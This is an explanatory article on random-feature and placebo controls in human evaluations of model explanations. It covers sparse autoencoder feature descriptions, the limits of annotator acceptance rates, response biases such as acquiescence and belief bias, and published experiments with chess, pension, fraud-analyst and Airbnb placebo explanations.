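# Random-feature controls in human studies of model explanations

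## What does it mean when people agree with a model's explanation?

A random-feature control is a comparison condition for studies in which people judge explanations of a machine-learning model. When someone claims that a property, such as the presence of emojis, accounts for what a model did or for a pattern in a dataset, researchers check the claim by showing people the case and the property and counting how many say that the property fits. For the control, they ask the same question about a randomly chosen property and compare the two counts. The control is roughly like the placebo group in a drug trial. Most of this work comes from explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of models intelligible to the people who build or use them.

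### Features and their descriptions

In this literature, a feature is a property that a model or an analysis method detects or uses, and people usually see it described in a short phrase. *SparseRM* (2025), a paper on predicting which answers people prefer, lists features inside Google's language model Gemma 2 with descriptions such as "Negation or disagreement" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

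A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, the activations of its artificial neurons. These neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that most neurons respond in contexts that can be quite unlike each other. Researchers commonly address this with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. One half turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the original activations from that list, while a constraint keeps nearly all the entries at zero. In that paper, fewer than 60 entries are non-zero for any one input, and the longest lists have about 131,000 entries. Because so few entries can be used at a time, each tends to respond to something fairly specific. These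 entries are called features, and a feature is active on an input if its entry is non-zero.

At this stage a feature is just a position in a list. Its description comes from a separate step, usually from another language model. Paulo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, to interpret a feature from 40 short snippets of text on which it was active, with the relevant words marked. They then tested whether a model could use the interpretation to tell snippets that activated the feature from ones that didn't. A description is therefore a guess from a sample, and it can be inaccurate even when the feature is real. When the sample held only the strongest examples, the descriptions were specific but failed to cover snippets that activated the feature more weakly.

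The same method works on differences between two texts. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied datasets in which people had compared two chatbot replies and marked the better one. They turned each reply into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. They used 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active on a typical pair. GPT-5 wrote each description after seeing five pairs on which the feature had a large value. A smaller model then read 300 further pairs and marked which reply showed the described property more. The researchers kept a description only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average across seven datasets, they kept about 20 of the 32 descriptions, including "emphasizes actionable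 steps and activities over abstract mindset advice". *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies much the same method to language models that act as judges, also with five examples per description.

### One item and one question

In an invented example, a user writes that she sleeps badly. Reply A tells her to get up at the same time every day and leave her phone outside the bedroom. Reply B tells her that good rest begins with a kinder attitude to oneself. An annotator (someone researchers recruit to label such material) prefers reply A. One of the sparse autoencoder's features, described as "gives concrete steps", is active on this pair. The researchers show the annotator both replies and the description, and ask whether the description explains why she preferred reply A. She says yes. The researchers repeat this over, say, 100 pairs and report the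 share of yes answers, which is the selection rate.

Her yes is ambiguous. The concrete steps may have decided her choice. But she may have liked reply A because it was brief, then accepted the description because reply A does give concrete steps. A yes/no question makes it easy to answer whether the description is true of reply A instead of whether it was her reason for choosing it, or the reverse. She may also be someone who says yes to most statements, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. Even a careful and honest answer depends on how well she knows her own reasons, and Movva and colleagues remark that people struggle to describe their reasoning accurately.

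Some studies avoid the problem by changing the task. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators used a feature's description to pick which of two similar texts activated the feature. They got an average of 43.67 out of 50 right with descriptions from the paper's own method, and 31.00 with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Guessing would get about 25 right, so 31, or 62%, is a weak result. The question about the sleep advice has no baseline that can be calculated this way, so researchers have to measure how often people say yes to an irrelevant feature.

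### Two things called agreement

Papers use "agreement" for two largely unrelated quantities. One is how often annotators accept the explanation they are shown. The other, inter-annotator agreement, is how often annotators give the same answer as each other.

In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), annotators checked automatically generated labels for the preference behind each possible choice in 200 sampled dilemmas. They accepted over 98.29% of the labels and agreed with one another 97.23% of the time. These figures measure different things, but they are so close that they are easy to misread as two confirmations of the same result.

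High inter-annotator agreement shows that people answer alike, whatever the answer is. Suppose two annotators judge ten chatbot pairs using the question about concrete steps. They agree perfectly if both always say yes or both always say no, but acceptance is 100% in the first case and zero in the second. If one always says yes and the other always says no, acceptance is 50% and they never agree. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, also measure only whether people answer alike. Neither percentage in the dilemma study gives the rate at which the same people would have accepted a wrong label.

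### Plausibility and faithfulness

Even if everyone accepts "gives concrete steps" for good reasons, we still have to ask what their acceptance is evidence for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the interpretation is faithful.

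Suppose that, in the invented item, a model predicts which reply people will prefer and picks reply A because it is longer. "Gives concrete steps" is a plausible explanation of the prediction, since reply A does give steps and people tend to like them, but it is false of the model. An annotator who sees only the two replies and the explanation can't tell that it is false.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to studies that measure whether explanations help people at a task, using the example of a fictional system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is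 wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they follow the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Their performance improves even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its decision.

The argument seems right about opinions, but it doesn't rule out other uses of human subjects. In discussing how to measure fidelity, Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention a test in which people see only the input and the explanation and predict the model's decision. Their predictions can then be checked against what the model did. The two-text test in *SAEExplainer* is similar, because the feature's recorded activity determines the correct answer. A yes to "does this explain why you preferred reply A?" can't be checked this way.

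Faithfulness is also hard to measure without people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and the proxies researchers use instead rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. That is probably part of why yes-rates from annotators, which are at least easy to collect, remain attractive.

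### What "80% accepted" leaves out

Say that annotators accept the feature in 80 of the 100 invented pairs. To find out what this is worth, the researchers run the pairs again with one change. Where the annotator would have seen "gives concrete steps", she sees the description of a feature that the researchers have drawn at random, for instance from those that are inactive on the pair. It might be "mentions the environment". The replies stay the same, and so does the wording of the question. This is the random-feature control, and the difference between the two results is the real-random gap:

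real-random gap = selection rate for real features − selection rate for random features

If annotators accept 76 of the 100 random features, the gap is 4 percentage points, and the 80% acceptance rate mostly reflects a readiness to say yes. If they accept 15, the same 80% leaves a gap of 65 points, and people are clearly responding to what the descriptions mean. Comparing acceptance rates alone can also rank two methods in the wrong order. A method whose features people accept 55% of the time, against 10% for random ones, has a gap of 45 points, which is much stronger evidence that people are responding to meaning than the 4-point gap between 80% and 76%.

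Even attentive annotators will usually agree with some random features. A randomly drawn feature might be "has a friendly tone", and reply A may well have one. Some irrelevant features fit by luck and others are vague enough to fit nearly any reply, which is another reason to measure how often annotators agree with random features.

In a variant without the yes/no question, annotators first write in their own words why they preferred a reply. A judge (a person or a language model) then decides whether the feature matches the written reason. The match rate is the share of items where it does, and the gap is again the rate for real features minus the rate for random ones.

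Movva and colleagues asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate 47 features that predicted people's preferences, with no decoys included. By median rating, all 47 were "interpretable" and 41 were "helpful" for understanding what people prefer. Interpretable here meant that the description was clear and easy to apply, so decoys might have scored just as well, since "uses emojis" is clear whether or not anyone cares about emojis. The helpfulness result is more interesting, but it is hard to say how many features with no bearing on preference the raters would also have called helpful. Movva and colleagues fairly call this exercise a basic "sniff test", and they do run a random-feature control on match rates elsewhere in the paper.

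### What the surveys say about control groups

Many papers on model explanations don't report asking people about them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a bibliographic database and could confirm a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. This figure is best treated as a lower bound, because they looked for human studies only among papers whose title or abstract contained terms such as "user evaluation", and so missed studies mentioned only in the body. An earlier survey that they cite, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found that one in five evaluated with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues also report that many of the 128 papers asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or had them compare the new method with an explanation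 that was clearly worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) complain in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* that many studies lack proper control groups. They point to a meta-review that could use only nine of the hundreds of studies it started with, because the rest did not meet criteria such as measuring how people perform without the AI.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the most concrete advice in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 user studies. They observe that if a study only compares explanation techniques with one another, one will always come out best, but readers can't tell whether any of them helped. They therefore recommend, in their checklist, a baseline without explanations and, in comparative studies, a baseline with other explanations, such as random ones.

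Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, think that showing no explanation is a poor baseline, because almost any explanation will raise people's satisfaction compared with none. They would compare against placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the case. A random feature is one kind of placebo. The choice of baseline is hardly in dispute for selection rates, because an annotator who sees no feature has nothing to accept or reject, so the comparison has to be with another feature.

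*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) already relayed this proposal as a way to measure the content of explanations more accurately. But *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) still calls placebo explanations "relatively underutilized" and says that very few studies use them as a comparison.

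## Do people accept explanations that have nothing behind them?

People often accept empty explanations, and psychologists had documented several reasons for this long before anyone showed people the features of a language model. These reasons lead to different predictions about how an annotator will respond to a random feature, and comparing real features with random ones corrects for some of them better than others. Fewer experiments have tested explanations of AI systems, and some of those were small. In some, people rated empty explanations about as highly as useful ones, but professional fraud analysts rated random explanations much lower than real ones.

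### The habit of saying yes

Acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes, is the simplest of these reasons. Because of it, "Is the weather good?" can get different answers from "Is the weather good or bad?", so guides to survey design advise against yes-or-no questions. In 1999 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated the effect at around 10%, according to Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers have found it in political surveys and personality questionnaires. One proposed explanation is that people think it is socially unacceptable to disagree with someone who seems to have authority.

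An annotator judging features is in much the same position as someone answering such a survey, and the descriptions she sees look like the output of a sophisticated method. If acquiescence affects her too, some of her yes answers will have nothing to do with the description, whether the feature is real or random.

Acquiescence is fairly easy to correct for because it raises the acceptance rates of both real and random features. Suppose that one annotator in ten says yes to everything, and that the others accept 80% of real features and 20% of random ones. The overall rates are then 82% and 28%. Acceptance of random features has risen by 8 percentage points, but the gap between real and random features has only shrunk from 60 points to 54. An effect of this size is also too small to explain a very high acceptance rate for random features, so if annotators accept three quarters of them, something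 other than acquiescence must be contributing.

### Reasons with no content

In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask people who were about to use a copying machine to let them go first. The person asking gave either a real reason, such as being in a hurry, an empty reason that only repeated the request (they needed to make copies), or no reason. When the favour was small, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one. When the favour was larger, it worked no better than giving no reason. *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises the psychologists' view as being that people consider the content of an explanation carefully only if something prompts them to. Langer and colleagues called the empty reasons "placebic", a term XAI researchers have adopted.

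This predicts that annotators will reject more random features when they put more effort into judging them. An annotator on her 150th pair of chatbot replies, with nothing at stake, has little reason to think about what a description means, so she should accept random features nearly as often as real ones. She should reject more of the random ones if a wrong answer costs her money or if she has to justify each answer.

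The analogy has limits. People at the copying machine were deciding whether to do someone a favour, and they could let a stranger go first without believing that the reason was any good. An annotator has to judge the reason itself. The stranger's empty reason was also true and on topic, while a randomly drawn feature often has nothing to do with the case.

*Beyond Satisfaction* makes a similar distinction. It treats restatements, tautologies and off-topic remarks as possible placebos, but puts random, misleading and false explanations in a separate category that it treats as generally unsuitable for a baseline. This is reasonable if a study tests whether an explanation teaches people anything. It is less convincing if the study tests whether a method picks the right features, because a method with no ability to pick would produce random ones. Still, explanations can be empty in different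 ways, and people seem to notice some kinds of emptiness more readily than others.

### Descriptions that fit anyone

In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them a supposedly individual profile. All the profiles were identical and consisted of general statements that apply to most people, yet the students rated them as good descriptions of themselves. Psychologists now call this the Forer effect.

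People tend to accept vague personality descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves, which is known as the Forer effect. Some feature descriptions, such as "has a friendly tone", are similarly general, so a few vague descriptions should get most of the yes answers for random features. Researchers can check this by looking at the rates for individual features as well as the average.

The parallel is closer than it may seem, because asking an annotator "does this explain why you preferred reply A?" is partly asking about her. She might find it easier to accept that she values clear advice than that she likes long replies. This is a guess, but if it is right, flattering descriptions have an advantage whether or not they are correct.

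A random-feature control reveals that people accept vague descriptions too readily, but it doesn't solve the problem. If people accept a vague description on nearly every item, they accept it both when the method picked it and when the researchers drew it at random. The description then adds almost nothing to the difference in acceptance rates between the method's picks and random ones, even when it was the reason for someone's choice.

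### Judging an explanation by what one already believes

Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it agrees with one's beliefs instead of by its logical strength. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, trace it to experiments on logical reasoning, including work by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard from 1983. González and colleagues give two valid arguments as an example. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. People call the argument about birds invalid more often because they know that birds fly.

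González and colleagues expect the bias to be common in paid annotation. People rely more on prior beliefs under time pressure, and annotators paid per task have an incentive to hurry. Neutral material such as Wikipedia passages also seems to provoke less careful thought than material people find threatening or offensive.

They tested how this affects studies of explanations. In one experiment, 123 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a passage and a question and predicted which words a model would give as its answer. One model was good at the task. The researchers had trained another to follow the silly rule of selecting the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs. Some participants also saw the ten words that an explanation method had scored as most important to the model.

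Without explanations, people predicted the silly model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, although they saw the model's answer after every question. They were apparently answering the question themselves and hoping that the model agreed. Explanations from a method called gradients raised their accuracy to 69%, and explanations from a more elaborate version called integrated gradients raised it to 58%. For the good model, integrated gradients did better, with 84% accuracy compared with 79% for gradients. A study with only the good model would therefore have favoured integrated gradients, even though it was worse at revealing unexpected behaviour.

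In another experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one was the silly model, they chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When a mediocre model replaced the silly one, accuracy was still 85% with gradients but fell to 52% with integrated gradients, which is about chance. In the easier comparison, people seem to have mostly recognised which model relied on sensible words, so their high score there doesn't show that they understood the integrated-gradients explanations.

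None of these explanations was empty, but the results suggest that annotators use their own sense of what is reasonable to fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. An annotator may accept "is polite" as the reason she liked a reply because politeness is a believable reason to like something. She may reject "uses fewer commas" even if having fewer commas made the text easier to read and did influence her. Belief bias therefore raises acceptance of believable random features and lowers acceptance of surprising real ones, and both effects narrow the gap in acceptance between real and random features. This is a more serious problem than acquiescence because the surprising features are often the ones researchers most want to find.

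### Placebo explanations for chess and pensions

To test their claim that almost any explanation satisfies people, Shymanski and colleagues taught chess tactics to 108 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Everyone practised on up to ten puzzles about forks and pins, and a program recommended the best move after each mistake. One of three groups saw only the recommendation. The second also saw placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which people could already infer from the recommendation. The third saw useful explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations. Participants then did up to five test puzzles without help and rated nine statements on a seven-point scale.

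The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of satisfaction with the practice section (p = 0.504), satisfaction with the program (p = 0.851), or how much the explanations explained the program (p = 0.213). (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike, and researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.) Test scores, which were higher for people who needed fewer moves and less time, averaged 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after placebos and 0.110 after no explanations. Only the difference between useful explanations and placebos was significant.

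Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, but their data are too weak to show this. A study with about 30 people in each group can easily miss a moderate difference, and the researchers did not test whether the ratings were equivalent. Placebo explanations also did not satisfy people significantly more than no explanations, so the data do not support the claim that motivated the study. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, because most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

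The researchers excluded test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 163 of the 371 attempts and left 70 people. Excluding attempts for slowness or mistakes is a problem because the test score itself measures speed and mistakes.

The same researchers did better in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They recruited 189 people through Prolific, another website for paid participants, and asked them when a hypothetical person should start to claim Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. They again used three groups, with 63 people in each. A typical placebo was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The useful version explained that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments.

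In a test without explanations, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for people who had seen placebos and 2.87 for people who had seen nothing. The difference between useful explanations and placebos was significant. The difference between useful explanations and none was not, except when the researchers measured performance by the bonus money people earned. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, indicated that the average errors of the placebo and no-explanation groups were within half a year of each other.

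This time the researchers also applied equivalence tests to the ratings. Satisfaction with the program was the same for placebos and useful explanations to within half a point on the seven-point scale, but only barely (p = 0.048). For the other two ratings, the tests established neither a difference nor an equivalence. Useful explanations averaged slightly higher on both, by about 0.3 standard deviations for how much they explained. So the headline result, that people found both kinds equally satisfying, holds for one of the three ratings. People who were more accurate on the test also tended to give higher ratings for the practice section and for how much the explanations explained, which suggests that these ratings partly measured how well the task had gone.

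Together, the two studies give decent evidence that performance can distinguish placebos from useful explanations when ratings don't do so clearly. They give no evidence that people prefer a placebo to no explanation. However, *Beyond Satisfaction* cites a study by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which placebos increased trust in a system for healthy choices as much as real explanations did, and one by Sabid Bin Habib Pias and colleagues in which placebos made people agree more with an AI classifier. Satisfaction ratings may be a poor way to detect such effects.

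### Good explanations of the wrong case

The chess and pension placebos contained very little, but researchers can also take a detailed explanation of one case and attach it to another. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity consumption. They used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges in place of human non-experts.

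For each of 60 weeks, a judge chose which of four ranges the forecast's error would fall into and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. In every condition it received the forecast, the inputs, a score for how much each input had influenced the forecast, and general statistics on the forecasting model's accuracy. In the basic condition it received nothing else. In the other conditions it also received a written explanation of either that week's forecast or a different week's.

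Accuracy was 0.450 with no explanation, 0.479 with the right one and 0.458 with a swapped one, and none of the differences was significant. Average confidence, in the same order, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90. Lukassen and colleagues interpret this to mean that confidence comes from the presence of text, not its content.

That interpretation may be right, but the figures are also compatible with the content of the explanations, and not just the presence of text, causing part of the increase in confidence. Confidence was significantly higher with the right explanations than with none (p = 0.002), while the increase with swapped explanations was just short of significant (p = 0.051). The difference between right and swapped explanations was not significant (p = 0.12).

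The accuracy figures are even harder to interpret. The forecast was wrong by between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge that always chose this range would have scored 0.483, slightly better than the judges did in any condition. The judges also always had the numbers that the explanations described, so even a perfect explanation would have told them little new. It is therefore unsurprising that replacing the explanation with the wrong one made no clear difference.

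Another experiment in the same paper found a larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues altered the inputs so that the household's recent consumption did not fit the season. They then generated new forecasts and explanations from these false inputs and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the inputs, which apparently made bad forecasts look sensible.

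It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people. Lukassen and colleagues say studies with humans are still necessary, and they suspect that people would be more easily impressed by fluent text. But language models don't reliably share human response habits. In English, the models Braun tested leaned towards "no", whereas people lean towards "yes".

### Why an empty explanation doesn't mean a score of 50%

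When people choose between two options and the explanation is random, researchers should measure how often they are right instead of assuming it is half the time. An experiment in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) shows why. The researchers asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to choose between two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, one trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The right answer was always the New York model, because the researchers tested both models on New York listings.

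Each participant made ten such choices. For each, they saw both models' predictions for a single listing, how far each prediction was from the true price, and a bar chart of importance scores for each model's features. For some participants these scores were random. For others they came from ridge or lasso regression, which are simple linear models, or from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. The study used two versions of the data, a "dense" one with 19 numerical features and a "sparse" one with eight additional features, most of them categories such as room type. The percentages of correct choices were as follows.

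| Source of the bar chart | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Dinu and colleagues were concerned that participants shown random charts were right 54.8% of the time. They suggest that these participants ignored the charts and chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned that this model was not always the better one. This strategy would give the right answer in five of the ten dense examples (50%) and six of the ten sparse ones (60%), which almost exactly matches the participants' scores. Dinu and colleagues describe this explanation as speculation that needs its own experiment.

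The other results look weaker when compared with random charts than with the 50% expected from guessing. People scored 54.2% with Lasso charts, but they did equally well with charts that contained no information. On the sparse data, people with SHAP charts scored 19.5 percentage points above chance but only 9.3 above people with random charts, and people with ridge charts did worse than those with random ones. Annotators who judge features also have other cues, especially the text of the replies. How often they accept random features will depend on the items, so researchers need to measure this on the same items they use for the real features.

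### The fraud analysts who noticed

The best evidence that people can recognise an empty explanation comes from *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). In this study, three professional fraud analysts reviewed suspicious online purchases and could approve each one, reject it or pass it on to a senior colleague. They decided using the transaction data alone, the data with a model's fraud score, or the data with both the score and an explanation of it. Each condition had 500 transactions.

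Each explanation listed six features that had supposedly pushed the score up or down. In three conditions, the features came from established methods. In the fourth, the researchers drew them at random from all the features available to the model. In the fifth, they used plainly irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

The type of explanation hardly affected the decisions. The analysts were right in 82.7% of cases with random explanations and 81.2% with irrelevant ones, compared with 80.9% to 83.2% with real explanations, depending on the method, and 82.2% with the score alone. The main measure, the share of possible revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, was also similar across the conditions.

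Analysts were significantly less confident in their decisions with random or irrelevant explanations than with real ones, and about as confident as with the model's score alone. They also rated the quality of the information on the screen far lower, even lower than when they had seen only the transaction data, although those data were still there along with the score. The empty explanations made them think less of everything else on the screen.

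This is hard to reconcile with the view that people are satisfied by anything in the form of an explanation. There is reason for caution, though, because there were only three analysts and they saw the random and irrelevant conditions last. By then they had together reviewed 1,500 transactions with real explanations and knew what these usually looked like, which probably made the fake ones stand out. But the order can't easily explain the whole result, because the ratings had been rising during the experiment and then fell sharply.

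Amarasinghe and colleagues take the unchanged decisions to mean that the analysts could not turn their doubts into better results. A more charitable interpretation is that the analysts sensibly ignored useless explanations, which would also leave the quality of their decisions unchanged. The real explanations did not improve decisions either, so the analysts had no benefit to lose. In an interview after the experiment, one analyst said that when an explanation did not make sense, they stopped using it and worked faster.

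### When people can tell

The fraud analysts' ratings differed between real and empty explanations, but those of the chess players and the people who planned pensions did not clearly differ. The studies differ in several ways, so the reason is uncertain. The analysts were experts, while most of the other participants were unfamiliar with what they were learning. The analysts also saw both real and empty explanations, while each participant in the other studies saw only one kind and had nothing to compare it with.

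People probably also accept some kinds of empty explanation more readily than others. "This move is the most advantageous" is true, relevant and unsurprising, while the last two digits of an IP address are a strange reason to suspect fraud. Shymanski and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss an image classification study by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, in which people thought a system less accurate after seeing explanations that went against their expectations. Shymanski and colleagues note that their own placebos did not violate any expectations. It seems likely that people notice when an explanation clashes with what they know but often fail to notice when it adds nothing.

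Confidence is harder to use as a measure. The analysts' confidence differed between the two kinds of explanation, but only in degree, and the language-model judges' confidence did not clearly differ. A person's confidence also depends on the difficulty of the case and the other information available, so it is only an indirect measure of what they think of an explanation.

Task performance can reveal that an explanation people rate highly is empty, but only if the real explanation contains something people need for the task and don't already have. This was true of the chess tactics and the pension rules, but not of the fraud scores, where real explanations helped no more than random ones. If people do equally well with real and random explanations, they may have been fooled by the random ones, or they may have correctly ignored both.

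An annotator who judges features of chatbot replies has some of the analysts' advantages. She understands advice about sleep well enough to see that "mentions the environment" has nothing to do with it, and if the researchers mix real and random features, she can compare them. She should therefore reject many random features. "Has a friendly tone" is harder to reject. If the reply is friendly, the description is accurate and relevant, like the chess placebo, but it may have had no influence on her choice. No test score could reveal the mistake, either. People would probably accept random features clearly less often than real ones, but a good deal more often than acquiescence alone would predict.

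## How is a random-feature control built?

How often annotators accept random features depends on the annotators and on where researchers get those features, how closely the features resemble the real ones, and how researchers ask about them. A poor choice on any of these can make the gap between acceptance rates for real and random features look much larger than it should, or sometimes smaller.

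### Where the random feature comes from

The simplest source of random features is the dictionary, the full list of features that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Movva and colleagues drew from it in a test on 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies for which annotators had explained in writing why they preferred one reply. A language model judged whether any of the four features active on a pair matched the written reason. For comparison, it also judged sets of four random inactive features.

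The same autoencoder learned all of these features and the same model described them, so the real and random descriptions are similar in style and concern the same kind of text. A lenient judge would be lenient about both. If the real features match the annotator's reason more often than the random ones do, this is good evidence that the features active on a pair are related to that reason.

However, a feature can be inactive on a pair even though its description is true of the preferred reply. The autoencoder keeps only the largest values, so weaker properties disappear. Because these features represent differences between two replies, "has a friendly tone" may well be inactive if both replies about sleep are friendly. An annotator who thinks only about reply A will still say that the description fits.

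Researchers should remove a random feature only if it is a near-synonym of the real one, because an annotator who accepts "offers practical instructions" in place of "gives concrete steps" hasn't made a mistake. Random features that fit by chance should stay. Chance fits are part of what the control measures, and removing them inflates the gap between real and random features. Near-synonyms are common enough that *SAEExplainer* measures them. It takes the 10% of feature pairs that are least alike inside the model and counts how many have descriptions among the most similar 10%.

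Researchers can also give each item another item's explanation. This is useful when explanations are whole paragraphs about one case and there is no dictionary to draw from. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled their explanations of electricity forecasts so that no week kept its own, which is called a derangement. An ordinary shuffle leaves one item with its own explanation on average, however many items there are. That hardly matters with 60 weeks, but in a study with ten items, a tenth of them would be lost as controls. About 37% of shuffles are derangements, so researchers can reshuffle until they get one.

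In a shuffle, every explanation appears once with the right item and once with a wrong one. The real and random sets therefore have the same lengths, tone and vocabulary, and differ only in the pairing. But an explanation may suit its new item well. An explanation of the forecast for one cold week in January may also fit the forecast for another, which makes the gap between the real and random sets too small.

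Some explanations list a model's inputs by name and give each one a numerical weight. Dinu and colleagues made their placebos by drawing the weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that add up to one and favours no input over another. They displayed real and random weights in bar charts of the same style. The input names were still real, so this control tests only whether the weights help. If real charts usually have one long bar and many short ones, and random charts don't, people could also learn to tell them apart without understanding either. Shuffling the real weights among the inputs would avoid this, because the bars would keep their lengths.

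The crudest control uses random words. In *Concept Induction using LLMs*, Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024) showed people two groups of images and two lists of seven concepts, and asked which list better described what one group had and the other lacked. For five additional image sets, one of the lists came from a random word generator. Nearly anyone who looks at the images will reject such a list, so random words can help identify participants who aren't looking, but they are a poor way to measure how readily people accept a wrong feature because almost any method would look impressive by comparison.

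### Other things called "random features"

Papers on interpretability also use "random feature" in two other senses, and neither refers to a placebo.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the interpretability of features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly sampled features averaged 52.8. The features with the most influence on one kind of grammatical agreement averaged 62.3, and those with the most influence on a classifier of people's professions averaged 81.5.

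"Random" here describes only how the features were sampled. The raters saw each feature with the texts on which it was active, and they wrote the descriptions themselves. The score of 52.8 therefore measures how interpretable a typical feature is. The 28.7-point difference between this score and 81.5 shows only that influential features were easier to interpret than typical ones, so it is not a real-random gap. The paper also reports an average of 32.6 for randomly sampled neurons, but these too were real neurons shown with their own texts. For a placebo, the researchers would have had to collect texts from many unrelated features, present them as the texts of a single feature and ask for the same rating. The published scores don't show whether people would have rated such a mixture at 5 or at 40.

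In *SAEExplainer*, the researchers amplify a feature inside the model by forcing it to a high value, then let the model continue openings such as "I think". They repeat this with two random features, called "random control features". A judge model then reads a description of the original feature and picks which of the three sets of texts came from it. The researchers adjust the amplification so that the features disturb the model's output by comparable amounts, since otherwise the judge might pick the strangest text.

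This tests what a feature does to the model's writing. The judge never sees a description of the random features, but the test has a known baseline, since guessing is right one time in three. In one layer of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the judge was right for 33% of features with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which is no better than guessing, and for 38% with the paper's own. In the five other layers of the main comparison, accuracy with the two kinds of description ranged from 57% to 77%.

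### Matching the random features to the real ones

In the invented example about sleep, suppose annotators accept the real feature, "gives concrete steps", on 80% of the pairs where it is active. The researchers could compare it with "discusses the rules of cricket", which annotators accept 3% of the time, or with "explains the reasons for its advice", which they accept 40% of the time. The gap is 77 percentage points with the first control and 40 with the second, although the method and the annotators are the same. Almost half of the larger gap exists only because cricket is obviously unrelated to advice about sleep.

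Whether the larger gap is misleading depends on the claim. If a dictionary is full of features like the one about cricket, then a method that avoids them does better than picking features at random, and the 77-point gap correctly measures that advantage. But researchers usually want to claim that the method found the right feature among those that could plausibly apply. For this claim, they need random features that resemble the real ones in the following respects.

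Length and wording are the easiest to match. A long description may seem better informed, but it also gives annotators more to object to, so it is hard to predict how a difference in length would affect the result. Wording can also reveal an explanation's source. In an example from Barua and colleagues, people's list for some pictures of shops used single words such as "Aisle" and "Produce", while GPT-4's list for the same pictures used mostly two-word phrases such as "Cash Register". A participant who came to prefer one style could choose it every time without looking at the pictures.

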